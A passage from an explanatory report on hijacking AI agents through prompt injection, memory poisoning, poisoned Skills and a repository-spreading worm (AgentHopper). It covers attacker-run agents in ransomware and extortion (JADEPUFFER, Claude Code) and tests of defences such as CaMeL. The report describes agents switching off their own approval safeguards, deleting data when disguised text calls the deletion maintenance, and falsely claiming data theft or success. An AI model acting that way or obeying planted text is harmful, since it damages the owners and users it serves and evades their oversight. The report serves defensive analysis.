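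The default role then let the researchers list the other AgentCore agents in the same account and region, download their code and read private conversations. They could also send requests to those agents, delete them and change their long-term memory. Zenity summarises the result as a takeover of all AgentCore agents within an AWS account and region. Spcnet.it's full headline mentions only the region, which could suggest that one prompt also reached other customers' agents, but Zenity did not claim this.

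The attack depended on two weaknesses, which AWS fixed about seven months apart. First, AgentCore still used the original version of the metadata service, which lacks the session requirement that AWS designed to block simple web requests for credentials. A tool meant for reading web pages could therefore obtain the credentials. Second, the credentials carried excessive permissions, so an attacker could do more with them.

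| Weakness | Who reported it, and when | What AWS did |
|---|---|---|
| An agent could hand over its temporary credentials | Zenity, December 2025 | Required sessions throughout AgentCore by February 2026 |
| The default role reached other agents | Unit 42, 17 November 2025, and Zenity, December 2025 | Added a warning after Unit 42's report, and narrowed the default permissions in September 2026 |

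Zenity's dates come from SC Media's summary of an article in The Register. Le Fil IA's *Un seul prompt a suffi à détourner tous les agents IA* (2026) also reports that AWS fixed the flaw and significantly tightened the default permissions. Unit 42 seems to have found both weaknesses too. According to zabuqasem in *AWS Security Digest #256*, an earlier Unit 42 article described the same kind of credential exposure in AgentCore's code interpreter.

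The role's broad permissions were the more serious weakness. If AWS had narrowed them first, Zenity's researchers could still have stolen one agent's credentials but could have done little with them outside that agent. AWS fixed the credential exposure first and left the role as powerful as before. Between February and September 2026, an attacker who hijacked an agent by other means could still have made it use those permissions. If the agent had a shell, the attacker might also have obtained its credentials, despite the session requirement.

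AWS's decision to change the default also weakens its earlier position that a warning was enough. The new default helps customers who deploy agents after the change, but those who deployed one earlier should check which role it has.

AgentCorruption doesn't fully fit Schneider's third category, because Zenity's researchers took the credentials and used them elsewhere. They hijacked an agent to get onto the identity path, and could then have returned to the trusted-agent path by altering other agents' memories. A defender could have noticed the credentials being used from an unfamiliar place.

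An attacker can sometimes obtain an agent's credentials without involving a model. Schneider describes a flaw in mcp-atlassian, a program that connects agents to the workplace tools Confluence and Jira. Someone without a login could make the program fetch cloud credentials from the metadata service.

In later statements, AWS has moved toward giving agents narrower permissions. Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026) reports that AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, wrote on 23 November that an agent working for an employee should at most inherit that employee's permissions. By the same reasoning, a public-facing agent like the one in Zenity's demonstration should have almost no permissions, because members of the public have none in the company's account. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* reports that AWS also announced a service that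 gives every agent and sub-agent its own verifiable identity, which would make agents easier to tell apart, though an agent with its own identity can still have too many permissions.

### An edit permission on Google's platform

In July 2026, Fadilpašić reported in *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent* that researchers had found a weakness in Google's AI platform similar to the one in AWS. They used a single edit permission to create a rogue agent. One compromised agent could then take over every other agent in the same project, the unit in which Google's customers group their cloud resources.

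The result resembles AgentCorruption, but the attack on Google's platform was much harder to start. Anyone who could type to the public agent could start Zenity's attack, while the one on Google's platform required a permission inside the victim's project. An attacker might have that permission as an employee or get it by stealing an employee's account, so the attack is more useful for extending an intrusion than for starting one.

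A hijacked agent could still provide that starting point if its owner had given it the edit permission, as companies might well do for an agent that maintains other agents. Anyone deciding how much to trust such an agent should therefore consider everything in the project, even if the permission looks minor.

### Shared memory and messages between agents

An agent's memory stores information from earlier conversations, such as a user's preferences or the solution to a recurring fault. The agent reads this memory when it starts a new task. If an attacker can use one agent to write to another agent's memory, the hostile text enters the second agent's prompt without appearing in any email, log or web page that the second agent opens.

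Torkura planted an instruction of this kind in the victim agent's memory, intended to make its later replies leak data. AgentCore turned the entry into a lasting memory record, so it remained after the session ended. If the owner narrows the first agent's role, the attacker can no longer use that agent to write to the memory, but the planted instruction stays there until someone deletes it.

The owner may also have trouble finding out what happened. By default, AWS's activity log, CloudTrail, doesn't record one agent reading or writing another's memory. Torkura switched on the additional logging and found that it recorded these events but hid the contents of each entry, so the owner would have to examine the memory itself to see what an agent had written.

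Agents that work together also send each other requests directly. In a separate study, Unit 42 attacked a sample application that AWS provides for training. In the application, a supervising agent passes work to three others that forecast energy use, advise on solar panels and reduce peak demand. The researchers got the application to reveal which agents it contained, then sent hostile instructions through it to the agent they wanted to reach. The attack relied on trust between agents within a single application.

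AWS suggested turning on a filter built into Bedrock, and Unit 42 confirmed that the filter could stop all of the attacks Unit 42 had written. This is a good result for text that a user types, but Shah's LogJack tests showed that text an agent picks up later is harder to filter. Other attackers would also try wording that Unit 42 had not tested.

### A program that spreads through code repositories

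An attack can spread further through code repositories than through an agent's memory, because developers in different companies copy and change the same code. At the Chaos Communication Congress in December 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger presented AgentHopper, a proof-of-concept program that uses coding agents to spread between repositories. heise online's *39C3* describes how it works.

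An attacker plants instructions in the text of one repository. When a developer opens that repository with a coding agent, the agent follows the instructions and infects the developer's machine. The agent then adds the same instructions to other repositories on the machine and uploads the changes through Git, the system developers use to share code. Other developers download the changes, and the process can repeat with their agents. The attacker doesn't need a password for any of these repositories, because each agent uploads the changes using its developer's access.

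Coding agents have different weaknesses, so a single attack would not work on all of them. Rehberger included separate instructions for each product and told the agent to follow the ones meant for it. The program could then pass, for example, from a developer using GitHub Copilot to a colleague using Amp. Rehberger wrote the program with help from Google's Gemini model.

Requiring a developer's approval is a weak safeguard if the agent can turn it off, and Rehberger had also found that many coding agents could change their own settings without asking. He got GitHub Copilot to switch on automatic approval for all of its tools, so the developer could no longer refuse a command. He also got Amp and AWS's Kiro to add a malicious tool to a project's settings, and the tool then ran code of his choice.

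Microsoft fixed the Copilot flaw in August 2025, and Anthropic, Amazon and others also fixed problems that Rehberger reported. He said attackers could not get around these fixes by slightly rewording their text. That is to be expected when software blocks an action regardless of the model's output. But he does not think anyone can reliably prevent prompt injection itself, so a new flaw in an agent's software could make a program like AgentHopper possible again.

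AgentHopper was a demonstration, and nobody used it to hijack a real company's agents. The Cline case shows a related danger. Its attacker very probably moved from one workflow to another, but the unauthorised release did not spread further on its own.

Researchers increasingly compare such attacks to malware. Schneider cites a study of the "promptware kill chain" by Brodt, Feldman, Schneier and Nassi (2026), who argue that prompt injection has developed from a single trick into an attack with several steps, including movement between connected systems. He also cites Jiang and colleagues (2026), who describe agents as carriers for worms, programs that spread between systems on their own. Their model does not require a flaw in the agents' code.

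Whether this kind of worm would spread depends on how many new infections each infected developer causes. Suppose a developer can upload to ten repositories, and two other people open each one with a coding agent. The planted text then has 20 chances to infect someone. If it succeeds 10% of the time, each infected developer infects two more on average, and the number of infections grows. At 4%, the average falls to 0.8, and the worm eventually dies out.

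Real numbers would vary widely, and colleagues often share the same repositories, so a worm might soon run out of new people to infect within one company. Many projects also require someone to review a change before it is merged into the main code. The calculation still shows that a safeguard can prevent a large outbreak without stopping every injection, although one successful injection may be enough for an attacker who wants a particular company's data.

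## Whether agents have deployed ransomware

According to the security company Sysdig, at least one attacker has used an AI agent to encrypt an organisation's data and demand payment, but the attacker ran the agent rather than hijacking someone else's. None of the main hijacks made public between July 2025 and September 2026 involved ransomware. The closest example of a hijacked agent deploying it is a demonstration by researchers.

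Headlines about "AI ransomware" can refer to four things. A criminal may have used a model to help write ransomware. A malicious program may call a model while it runs. An attacker may run an agent that carries out an extortion attack. Or an outsider may hijack a company's agent and make it deploy ransomware against that company. There is evidence for the first three, but it doesn't show that the fourth has happened.

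### Models that write ransomware, and malware that calls a model

A criminal can use a model to write ransomware without using an agent. Anthropic's August 2025 threat report describes a seller who developed ransomware with Claude's help and offered it to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. No model is involved by the time such a program reaches a victim, so the usual defences against ransomware apply.

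PromptLock, by contrast, needs a model each time it runs. The security company ESET found it in late August 2025 on VirusTotal, a website where people submit suspicious files for checking. SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real* explains that the program contained fixed prompts for GPT-OSS 20B, a model that OpenAI lets anyone download. The model wrote scripts in response, and the program used them to attack the machine it was on.

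ESET had found a research prototype. Academics at New York University contacted the company and pointed it to their paper on what they call "Ransomware 3.0". Their system explores a machine, finds sensitive files, chooses an attack such as encryption, and writes a ransom note tailored to the victim, all without a human. The academics also warned that an attacker could disguise such a program as a useful tool with an AI feature, so a company might install it willingly.

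Because the model writes new scripts, security software that searches for known malicious code may have less to recognise. But PromptLock is not a hijacked agent, because its instructions come from its author and it doesn't need the victim to have an agent. The researchers also considered a version that would look for a model already running on the victim's network, or steal the keys to a commercial one. The Nx malware likewise used agents it found on developers' laptops.

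### Extortion with Claude Code

The same Anthropic report describes an attacker who used Claude Code against several organisations, including a defence contractor, healthcare providers and a financial institution. According to SecurityWeek, the attacker scanned the internet for targets, then used the agent to break in, move between systems and steal data. The attacker listed preferred methods in a file of standing instructions that Claude Code reads. Liu and colleagues tested poisoned rules files of the same kind, but here the attacker was the agent's user and didn't need to trick anyone into installing the file.

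Claude Code also helped with the extortion. It analysed the stolen data to work out how much to demand and wrote ransom notes designed to put psychological pressure on each victim. Some demands exceeded $500,000.

This case is good evidence that an attacker-run agent has conducted extortion, since Anthropic could examine the accounts involved before banning them. SecurityWeek treated it as proof that AI-powered ransomware was real, but according to Anthropic, the attacker threatened to publish the data instead of encrypting it. This difference matters to victims because backups, which can restore encrypted files, don't prevent an attacker from publishing stolen medical records.

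The ransomware case that Unit 42 investigated did involve encryption, but Sysdig's case has much more detailed evidence of what the agent did.

### JADEPUFFER's first attack

*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), published on 1 July, describes what Sysdig considers the first documented case of "agentic ransomware", an extortion attack that a language model ran from start to finish. Sysdig uses the name JADEPUFFER for the operator, though many press reports use it for the agent.

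The agent got in through an internet-facing server running Langflow, an open-source program for building AI applications. A flaw in Langflow let anyone run code on the server without logging in. The Decoder's *JADEPUFFER is the first agentic ransomware operation* reports that Langflow's developers had fixed the flaw in April 2025, more than a year before the attack. The server's operator had not installed the fix.

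Once inside, the agent searched the server for keys to AI services, cloud credentials, cryptocurrency wallets and database passwords. It copied the records in Langflow's own database and looked for other systems on the internal network. It found a storage service that still accepted its default password, and a file there contained another set of keys. The agent set the server to contact the attacker every 30 minutes.

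The main target was a separate server, also exposed to the internet. It ran a MySQL database and Nacos, a program that stores settings for a company's other software. The agent logged in to the database with the password of its most powerful user. It then attacked Nacos in several ways at once, including by exploiting a weakness known since 2021 and using a public default signing key. It also used its database access to add its own administrator account.

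The agent then used an encryption function built into MySQL to encrypt 1,342 configuration items, by Sysdig's count. It deleted the originals and their history, and left a note demanding payment in Bitcoin. It then began deleting entire databases, which it ranked in code comments by how profitable they were to destroy. In one comment, the agent claimed that it had already copied the data to another server, but Clark found no evidence that it had.

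The techniques were old, and so was holding databases to ransom. Clark's report mentions earlier MySQL ransom campaigns whose operators reused the same contact addresses across thousands of victims. They could attack that many victims without an agent because many exposed databases have the same weaknesses. An agent can also handle a server that doesn't behave as expected.

### Evidence that an agent did the work

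The best evidence for this ability is a sequence that lasted less than a minute. The agent created its administrator account in Nacos and tried to log in 12 seconds later, but failed. After another 12 seconds, it tested two possible explanations at once. It deleted the faulty account and created a new one by a different method 31 seconds after the failed login, then logged in successfully 11 seconds later.

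A person would have struggled to read the error, find the cause and write a 15-line correction in that time. Someone might manage it once by pasting the error into a chatbot, but the agent responded to failures this way throughout the attack, in which Sysdig counted more than 600 separate pieces of code. When one database could not be deleted because other records depended on it, the agent's next attempt dealt with that specific obstacle. A fixed script could have been as fast, but only if its author had anticipated each of these failures.

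The comments in the code are weaker evidence. They explain the purpose of each step, which models do routinely but people rarely do in code they intend to use once. A model therefore probably wrote the code, but the comments don't establish whether a model or a person decided what to do next. The same was true of the eight-minute intrusion into an AWS account that Sysdig described earlier.

Clark also reports that, in sessions weeks apart, the agent read ordinary text planted on the target and acted in a way that made sense only if it had understood the text. This would be strong evidence of a language model, but Sysdig published neither the text nor the agent's response, so outsiders can't judge it. If the account is right, defenders can influence an attacker's agent by planting text for it to read, much as attackers do to a company's agent.

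The evidence makes it very likely that an agent carried out the technical work, but it doesn't show that the agent decided to attack anyone. Juraj Janosik, head of AI at ESET, told Hindustan Times that nothing suggested the agent had chosen the target, set the scope or started the operation.

Clark later said much the same. According to ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'*, he clarified that a human had set up the infrastructure, found the initial credentials and chosen the victim. This fits most of his original report, but "end-to-end" overstated the agent's part in the attack.

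### Where the database password came from

The hardest part of the attack was getting the password of the database server's most powerful user. The server was open to the internet, so anyone with that password could have encrypted or deleted everything on it.

Clark wrote in his July report that Sysdig had not seen the agent collect this password and did not know its origin. Financial Express' *All about JadePuffer and why world’s first AI-ransomware attack needed a human* gives a later explanation, that a human obtained the password in an earlier, unrelated break-in and gave it to the agent. It's unclear how Sysdig established this. Clark also wrote in July that Sysdig could not see the agent's instructions or configuration, so the explanation may be an inference from the agent having a password it had not been seen stealing.

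Either way, the attack is weak evidence that breaking into an AI application server lets an attacker reach a company's production database, although the keys on such servers make this a reasonable worry. Sysdig describes the agent as moving from the Langflow server to the database server, and it did use the first machine to attack the second. But Sysdig did not see it find anything on the first machine that gave it access to the second. With the password it used, it could have attacked the database from any computer on the internet.

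### What Sysdig was in a position to see

Almost everything known about this attack comes from Sysdig, which, as The Decoder notes, sells products for detecting this kind of attack. When The Decoder covered it in early July, neither the victim, the police nor any other security company had confirmed it. Sysdig published technical details that other companies can compare with their own records, but those details can't confirm what happened to the unnamed victim.

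Some of Sysdig's wording suggests that the Langflow server was a decoy, though Sysdig does not say so in either report. Sysdig writes that a file of stolen keys was saved "inside the jail" and logged as a captured artifact, and it refers to text "planted" for the attacker to find. It also recorded the agent's code in great detail. When the operator returned to the server later in July, the flaw was still there and Sysdig was still watching. An ordinary company that knew of the break-in would probably have fixed the server by then.

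If the inference is right, the internal storage service and its default password may also have been bait. The agent's success in finding keys there would then be weak evidence of how well it would do in a real company's network.

The database server seems more likely to have been real. Sysdig calls it the victim's production server and removed the names of customer databases from the code it published. But Sysdig's evidence about that server comes from code it captured on the Langflow machine, so it saw the attack from the attacker's side. The figure of 1,342, for instance, comes from a second version of the ransom note, which the agent wrote two minutes after the first. The agent probably got the number by counting the records, but agents have reported false successes before, as Claude did in the GTG-1002 campaign. Confirmation from the victim would settle whether the server and the damage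 were real.

### Why the first attack was closer to a wiper

Ransomware attackers make money by keeping the decryption key and selling it to the victim. In this attack, the agent generated a random key, displayed it once in the program's output and encrypted the data with it. Clark concludes that the key was never stored or sent anywhere, so the victim could not have recovered the data by paying.

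That conclusion may be slightly too strong, because many agents keep the output of their commands in their history, and the operator might have been able to find the key there. But the key would have restored only the configuration items. The agent had deleted whole databases without encrypting them first, and there is no evidence that it kept a copy.

The effect on the victim was therefore close to that of a wiper attack. The operator probably wanted money, since the agent left a demand and a contact address, but paying would almost certainly have achieved nothing for the victim.

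A ransom payment might not have reached the operator. The Bitcoin address in the note is an example used throughout Bitcoin's developer documentation, so the model may have repeated it from its training data. It is also a working address that has received about 46 bitcoin. Clark could not tell whether the model had made a mistake or the operator controlled the address.

Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, thinks these mistakes point to an amateur. Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, quotes him as saying that the operator let a model encrypt a system without making sure anyone stored the key. He also says the operator failed to supply their own Bitcoin address, a stronger claim than Sysdig's evidence supports. More broadly, he argues that treating the agent as the attacker makes people forget the person who directed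 it and can be held responsible.

The case also suggests a danger in leaving this work to an agent without close supervision. A criminal who understood ransomware would have saved the key, if only to get paid. An unskilled one may not notice that the agent failed to save it, and the victim loses the data permanently. Easier attacks could therefore cause more destruction, even if few attackers want it.

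### The encryptor built for AI systems

On 20 July, Clark (2026) reported in *JADEPUFFER evolves* that the agent had returned to the same Langflow server with ENCFORGE, a purpose-built encryption program. It targets about 180 types of file, including trained AI models, the data used to train them and the indexes that AI applications search. No common threat-intelligence tool recognised it when Sysdig checked.

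| | First attack | Second campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Configuration items and databases on one server | About 180 types of file across a machine |
| Means of encryption | A function built into the database | A purpose-built program |
| What happened to the key | The agent displayed it once and apparently did not save it | The program locks it so that only the operator can recover it |
| Could payment restore the data? | Almost certainly not | Yes, if the operator cooperated |
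| Evidence of data theft | Only the agent's own claim | None |

The change to the key makes ENCFORGE ransomware in the full sense, because the operator can sell the victim a way to recover the files. The program encrypts files with a fresh key, then encrypts that key with a second one. Only the operator holds the matching key that decrypts it, so the agent doesn't have to store anything.

The agent adapted again when its attempt to download ENCFORGE failed. It wrote and revised six scripts in about five and a half minutes to get the program running outside the isolated environment that contained Langflow. Help Net Security's *JadePuffer returns with ransomware built to target AI models and infrastructure* (2026) reports that this second attempt to deploy ENCFORGE succeeded.

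The attack's effect is less clear. Sysdig's report doesn't give the number of encrypted files, name a victim or explain how the program got onto the machine after the download had failed. If the server was a decoy, ENCFORGE may not yet have caused anyone to lose data. A label in the agent's commands led Clark to believe that the operator was tracking several targets, but he identified no others.

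Clark also writes that the operator improved "in only a matter of days", which seems to be counted from the publication of Sysdig's first report. The agent's earlier sessions were weeks apart, so the operator had been active for some time before the report and may have been developing ENCFORGE all along. It's unknown whether a person or a model wrote ENCFORGE.

The evidence linking the two campaigns is more convincing. Both ransom notes gave the same email address, and both attacks came from the same IP address. Sysdig had already published these details, so someone else could have copied them, but an impostor would have had little reason to send victims to another criminal's mailbox.

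Sysdig estimates that rebuilding one production model costs $75,000 to $500,000 in computing and engineers' time. It does not show its calculation, and the figure is for a typical company's customised model, so it could be far too high or too low for a particular victim. A trained model is a set of files, which a company can back up like any others. Companies that have kept copies can therefore restore encrypted models, contrary to Sysdig's statement that they cannot, and the same report recommends keeping copies. Many companies may not have thought of doing so, and one that stores its training data on the same machine could also lose the means of rebuilding the model.

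ENCFORGE has no function for sending data out, and Sysdig saw no sign of data theft in the second campaign. A victim with protected backups would therefore have little reason to pay the ransom.

### Getting a company's own agent to deploy ransomware

The JADEPUFFER agent belonged to the attacker. It broke into an AI application server through a flaw in Langflow, which it treated like any other unpatched program. Neither campaign involved planting text to steer an agent that the victim had deployed.

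A demonstration from December 2025 comes closer. Researchers at Cato Networks, a network security company, altered a Claude Skill for making animated images. A Skill is a package of instructions and code that Claude loads for a particular kind of job. They added a function that looked like a normal part of the work but fetched and ran a program from elsewhere. When Claude used the Skill on a test machine, the function started MedusaLocker, ransomware that criminals had been using for years.

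The user had to install the package and approve it. This safeguard failed because, after a single approval, the code could change files and contact outside addresses without further approval. A user who looked only at the package's stated purpose would have thought they were approving the creation of an image.

The attacker in this scenario controls the package, and the agent can access whatever the user's machine allows. The agent is hijacked by the definition used here, but the attacker didn't need to manipulate the model into encrypting anything. The agent ran code that its user had approved, and that code encrypted the files, much as a malicious program disguised as an ordinary application would. Cato's demonstration shows that an agent can deliver ransomware if its user installs a malicious package, but not that text in a log or a bug report could achieve the same.

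Outside the laboratory, attackers have added destructive instructions to Amazon Q and prepared false tool descriptions on an AWS decoy. These texts show that attackers have thought of using other people's agents this way, but neither reached an agent.

Attackers may also have practical reasons to prefer their own agents for extortion. An attacker needs the decryption key to sell it, so a hijacked agent would have to send the key out or use one the attacker had prepared. Egress controls could block the agent from sending the key. If the agent made up a key, as JADEPUFFER's apparently did, the attacker would have nothing to sell. Operators who run their own agents can watch for such mistakes and correct them, though the first JADEPUFFER attack shows that not all of them do.

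### Destruction without a ransomware program

These obstacles don't apply if the attacker only wants to destroy data, and they matter less if the attacker steals a copy first and demands money for its return. In either case, the commands already built into the victim's systems may be enough.

In the first JADEPUFFER attack, the agent logged in to the database server as an administrator and used MySQL's own functions to encrypt some data and delete the rest. Security software that scans a server for malicious files might have found nothing there, because the agent used commands that administrators are allowed to give and didn't install an encryption program.

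A cloud account offers similar opportunities to anyone with the right permissions. Suppose the online shop's repair agent has a role that can delete stored files, because it sometimes has to clear out old logs. An attacker plants text in the log that makes the customer records look like leftover files filling up the disk. If the agent believes the text, it sends an ordinary deletion request with the shop's own credentials, and the cloud provider carries it out. If the role also covers the backups, the agent can delete those too.

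A model's safety training may protect less against destructive file deletion than against ransomware. Many models would refuse to write a program that encrypts a company's files and demands payment, because that request is suspicious in almost any setting, but deleting old files is a normal part of maintaining a server. Disguise made a large difference in Shah's LogJack tests, so an attacker who describes destruction as routine maintenance might well succeed more often than one who asks for ransomware.

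Such an attack would also be easy to misclassify. The cloud provider's records would show the shop's own agent deleting the shop's files with valid permissions, and there would be no ransom note or malicious program. Unless someone kept the log entry containing the instruction to delete them, the owner might conclude that the agent had misunderstood its task and overreached. Some hijacks of this kind could therefore be recorded as accidents, and a search for ransomware cases would miss them.

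## Whether hijacking can be prevented or only contained

To prevent hijacking, an owner has to stop planted text from steering the agent at all. To contain it, the owner assumes that some planted text will succeed and limits what the agent can do afterwards. The argument for relying on containment runs as follows:

1. Language models do not reliably separate instructions from data.
2. Attackers can try many times and adapt their text after each failure.
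3. The effect of a command depends on the agent's permissions, whatever the agent intended.
4. Therefore, an agent's safety has to rest on limits outside the model.

David C advises owners to judge the possible damage by asking what an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, and to beware of any product that claims to stop prompt injection. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) calls instructions alone "a weak defense". This view carries some weight because OpenAI trains models to follow instructions safely, but it also leaves customers responsible for much of the protection.

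### Near-zero rates and adaptive attacks

Some recent models hardly ever follow planted text, which seems to count against the claim that models can't separate instructions from data. In Shah's LogJack tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued a planted command. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 1% of attacks from a public competition between human attackers worked on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. People also receive instructions and information in the same language and can usually tell them apart. Perhaps a well-trained model could become as reliable without a separate channel for instructions.

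However, these rates come from texts written before the model was tested, sometimes to fool a different model. A real attacker can write new text for the model they are attacking. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 published defences this way. Their automated attacks proposed a text, scored the result and used the score to propose a better one. More than 500 people also tried to break some of the defences in an online competition.

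| Type of defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO) | Adds text or markers that stress the trusted instructions | Above 95% for all three |
| Training (Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign) | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Filtering (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor) | Uses a separate detector to flag hostile text | 71% for PIGuard, above 90% for the others |
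| Hidden checks (Data Sentinel, MELON) | Tests whether the text has changed the model's behaviour | Every case for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON if the attacker knew how it worked |

The researchers tested ten of the 12 defences against prompt injection. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are mainly defences against jailbreaks. Most of the 12 had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, for example, had let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks.

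Nasr and colleagues gave their automated attacks plenty of computing power and, against the filters, access to the filter's confidence score, which a criminal would rarely see. They tested whether each defence could fail and did not estimate how much effort a real attacker would need to break it. But the human attackers did better with less information. They collectively succeeded in every scenario in one subset, compared with 69% for an automated search.

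Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested newer models in November 2026. In each of their 100 invented scenarios, an agent handled an ordinary request, such as booking a tutoring session. The last tool result contained text meant to make it do something unrelated, such as recording someone's blood pressure. Sixteen attacking agents, all running on Gemini 4 Argon, worked in teams that shared notes and their best texts. Together they had up to 320 tries at each scenario.

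| Model under attack | Scenarios resisted within 150 tries | Scenarios resisted within the full budget |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

When weaker Gemini models attacked, Argon resisted for 150 tries in every scenario. A model's score therefore depends partly on which model attacks it, and an unchanged agent could become easier to hijack when someone releases a stronger model.

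The conditions favoured the attackers because the researchers had switched off Google's defences outside the model and the planted goals were harmless, so the target had no reason to refuse them as dangerous. The researchers argue that harmless steps can still add up to an attack. Listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are each routine maintenance, but together they amount to ransomware. In a smaller test on Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's outside defences on, the attack succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios with up to 25 tries.

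These results show that a model can resist nearly all known attacks and still fail against a persistent attacker. This is enough to support the claim that models don't *reliably* separate instructions from data, but it doesn't mean that a third of attacks on a company's Argon agent would succeed.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't affect the others. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is:

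1 − (1 − p)^n

If planted text works 0.5% of the time and an attacker makes 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. To keep that chance to 5%, the owner would need a model that follows only about one planted text in 3,900.

Real attack attempts are rarely independent of one another. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for adaptive attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments. The success rate was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have been about 38% after ten and 99% after 100. A likely reason for the difference is that some tasks are easy to attack and others resist almost any number of attempts.

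In an extreme case, one agent in 100 might obey an attacker half the time and the rest might never obey. The average success rate would still be 0.5%, but 200 attempts against one randomly chosen agent would have only about a 1% chance of success. An attacker with no particular target could try 200 different agents once each, and would again have about a 63% chance of hijacking at least one.

An attacker who learns from failures can also do better than the formula predicts. In the test on Argon, the attacking agents succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 tries. A constant success rate would have brought them to about 26% by the end of their budget, but they reached 34%, which suggests that their texts improved.

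Early detection can greatly reduce the risk of a successful attack. Suppose each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, and the owner notices one in 20 failed attempts and immediately shuts the attacker out. The attacker's chance of getting through before being shut out is about 9%, compared with 63% without detection. If the owner notices only one in 100 failures, the chance is about 32%. Halving the success rate of each attempt, without any detection, would only reduce it to 39%. Watching for failed tool calls, as David C advises, could therefore reduce the risk more than a considerable improvement in the model.

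But the owner can detect only attempts on their own agent. An attacker can test attacks on a copy, as someone apparently did in the attempt Microsoft observed, and then send the real agent only the text that worked. Testing on a copy is easier with a project's public pipeline agent, whose configuration anyone can read, than with a company's internal one.

### Permissions and intentions

The cloud interface checks whether an agent has permission to make a request but can't check why the agent is making it, so the permissions limit the damage a hijacked agent can do directly. Improving the model's training is still worthwhile because it can make hijacking less frequent. An agent that obeys one planted text in 10,000 is safer than an agent with the same permissions that obeys half of them.

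Permissions can also be too coarse to separate what the owner wants from what the owner doesn't. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that processes invoices and notices that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse. The agent may be allowed to pay the vendor the amount required, but nobody has authorised it to commit the company to a new contract. A hijacker could exploit the same gap without exceeding the agent's permissions. OpenAI recommends limiting an agent's authority to its current task and requiring separate approval for new commitments.

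Limiting an agent's actions doesn't stop it from misleading people. Suppose planted text leads the shop's repair agent to report that the backups are corrupt and safe to delete. If an engineer believes the report and deletes them, the attacker has used the engineer's permissions, which restrictions on the agent's role don't affect.

Even so, some direct evidence suggests that checks outside the model hold up better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine defence configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The only one that held was a filter in ordinary program code that checked the model's answers before users saw them, and it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Harmful shell commands are harder to filter than known secrets, because a program can search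 an answer for a known secret, while a list of harmful commands will always have gaps, as MS-Agent's did.

### CaMeL

The best alternative to containment is to design an agent so that untrusted text never determines which actions it takes. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich presented such a design, called CaMeL. Suppose an employee asks a CaMeL agent to send meeting notes to the colleague who requested them at the meeting.

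1. One model reads only the employee's request and writes a plan, which in this case is to open the notes, find the colleague's address in them and send the notes there. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that the plan is a program in a restricted version of the language Python.
2. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the plan one step at a time.
3. To find the address, the interpreter gives the notes to a second model, which has no tools and can only return information.
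4. The interpreter labels each piece of data with where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against the owner's policy. The policy might forbid sending internal notes to anyone outside the company, for example.

The notes might contain a hidden instruction from an attacker to delete the company's files. The instruction could mislead the second model, but that model has no tool for deleting files and can't add a step to the plan. The attacker might still get the model to return the wrong address, so the agent also needs the policy check.

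If the labels and policies are correct, untrusted text can't add an action to the plan or openly send data where the policy forbids it. This guarantee is much stronger than a low success rate, because an attacker gains nothing by repeating an attack that the design rules out. CaMeL is a limit outside the model, so it supports the conclusion of the argument for containment, but it also shows that such limits can prevent some hijacks outright.

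The guarantee has gaps. Narisetty and colleagues point out that CaMeL trusts everything its user enters, even text pasted from a stranger. It isn't designed to prevent misleading summaries. Information can also leak indirectly, for example through whether the program stops with an error, and CaMeL's designers demonstrated such leaks.

CaMeL also completes fewer tasks. Narisetty and colleagues report that it completed 77% of tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. None of the benchmark's attacks succeeded within the limits of CaMeL's guarantee. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes these drawbacks as comparatively modest. But in *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) compared ten defences on five models and found that CaMeL was the most effective overall but reduced task completion more than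 any other defence on four of the models. Several of these were small models, which may have been worse at writing plans.

Narisetty and colleagues warn that researchers have mostly tested designs like CaMeL against fixed attacks, just as they once tested the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. AutoDojo provides a limited adaptive test, in which a model rewrites the planted text over six rounds. The rewriting raised the attack's success rate against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini from zero to 28.0%. Ma and colleagues consider CaMeL immune to such rewording as long as its policies are correct. But six rounds is a short test, and a more determined attacker might look for mistakes in the policies instead.

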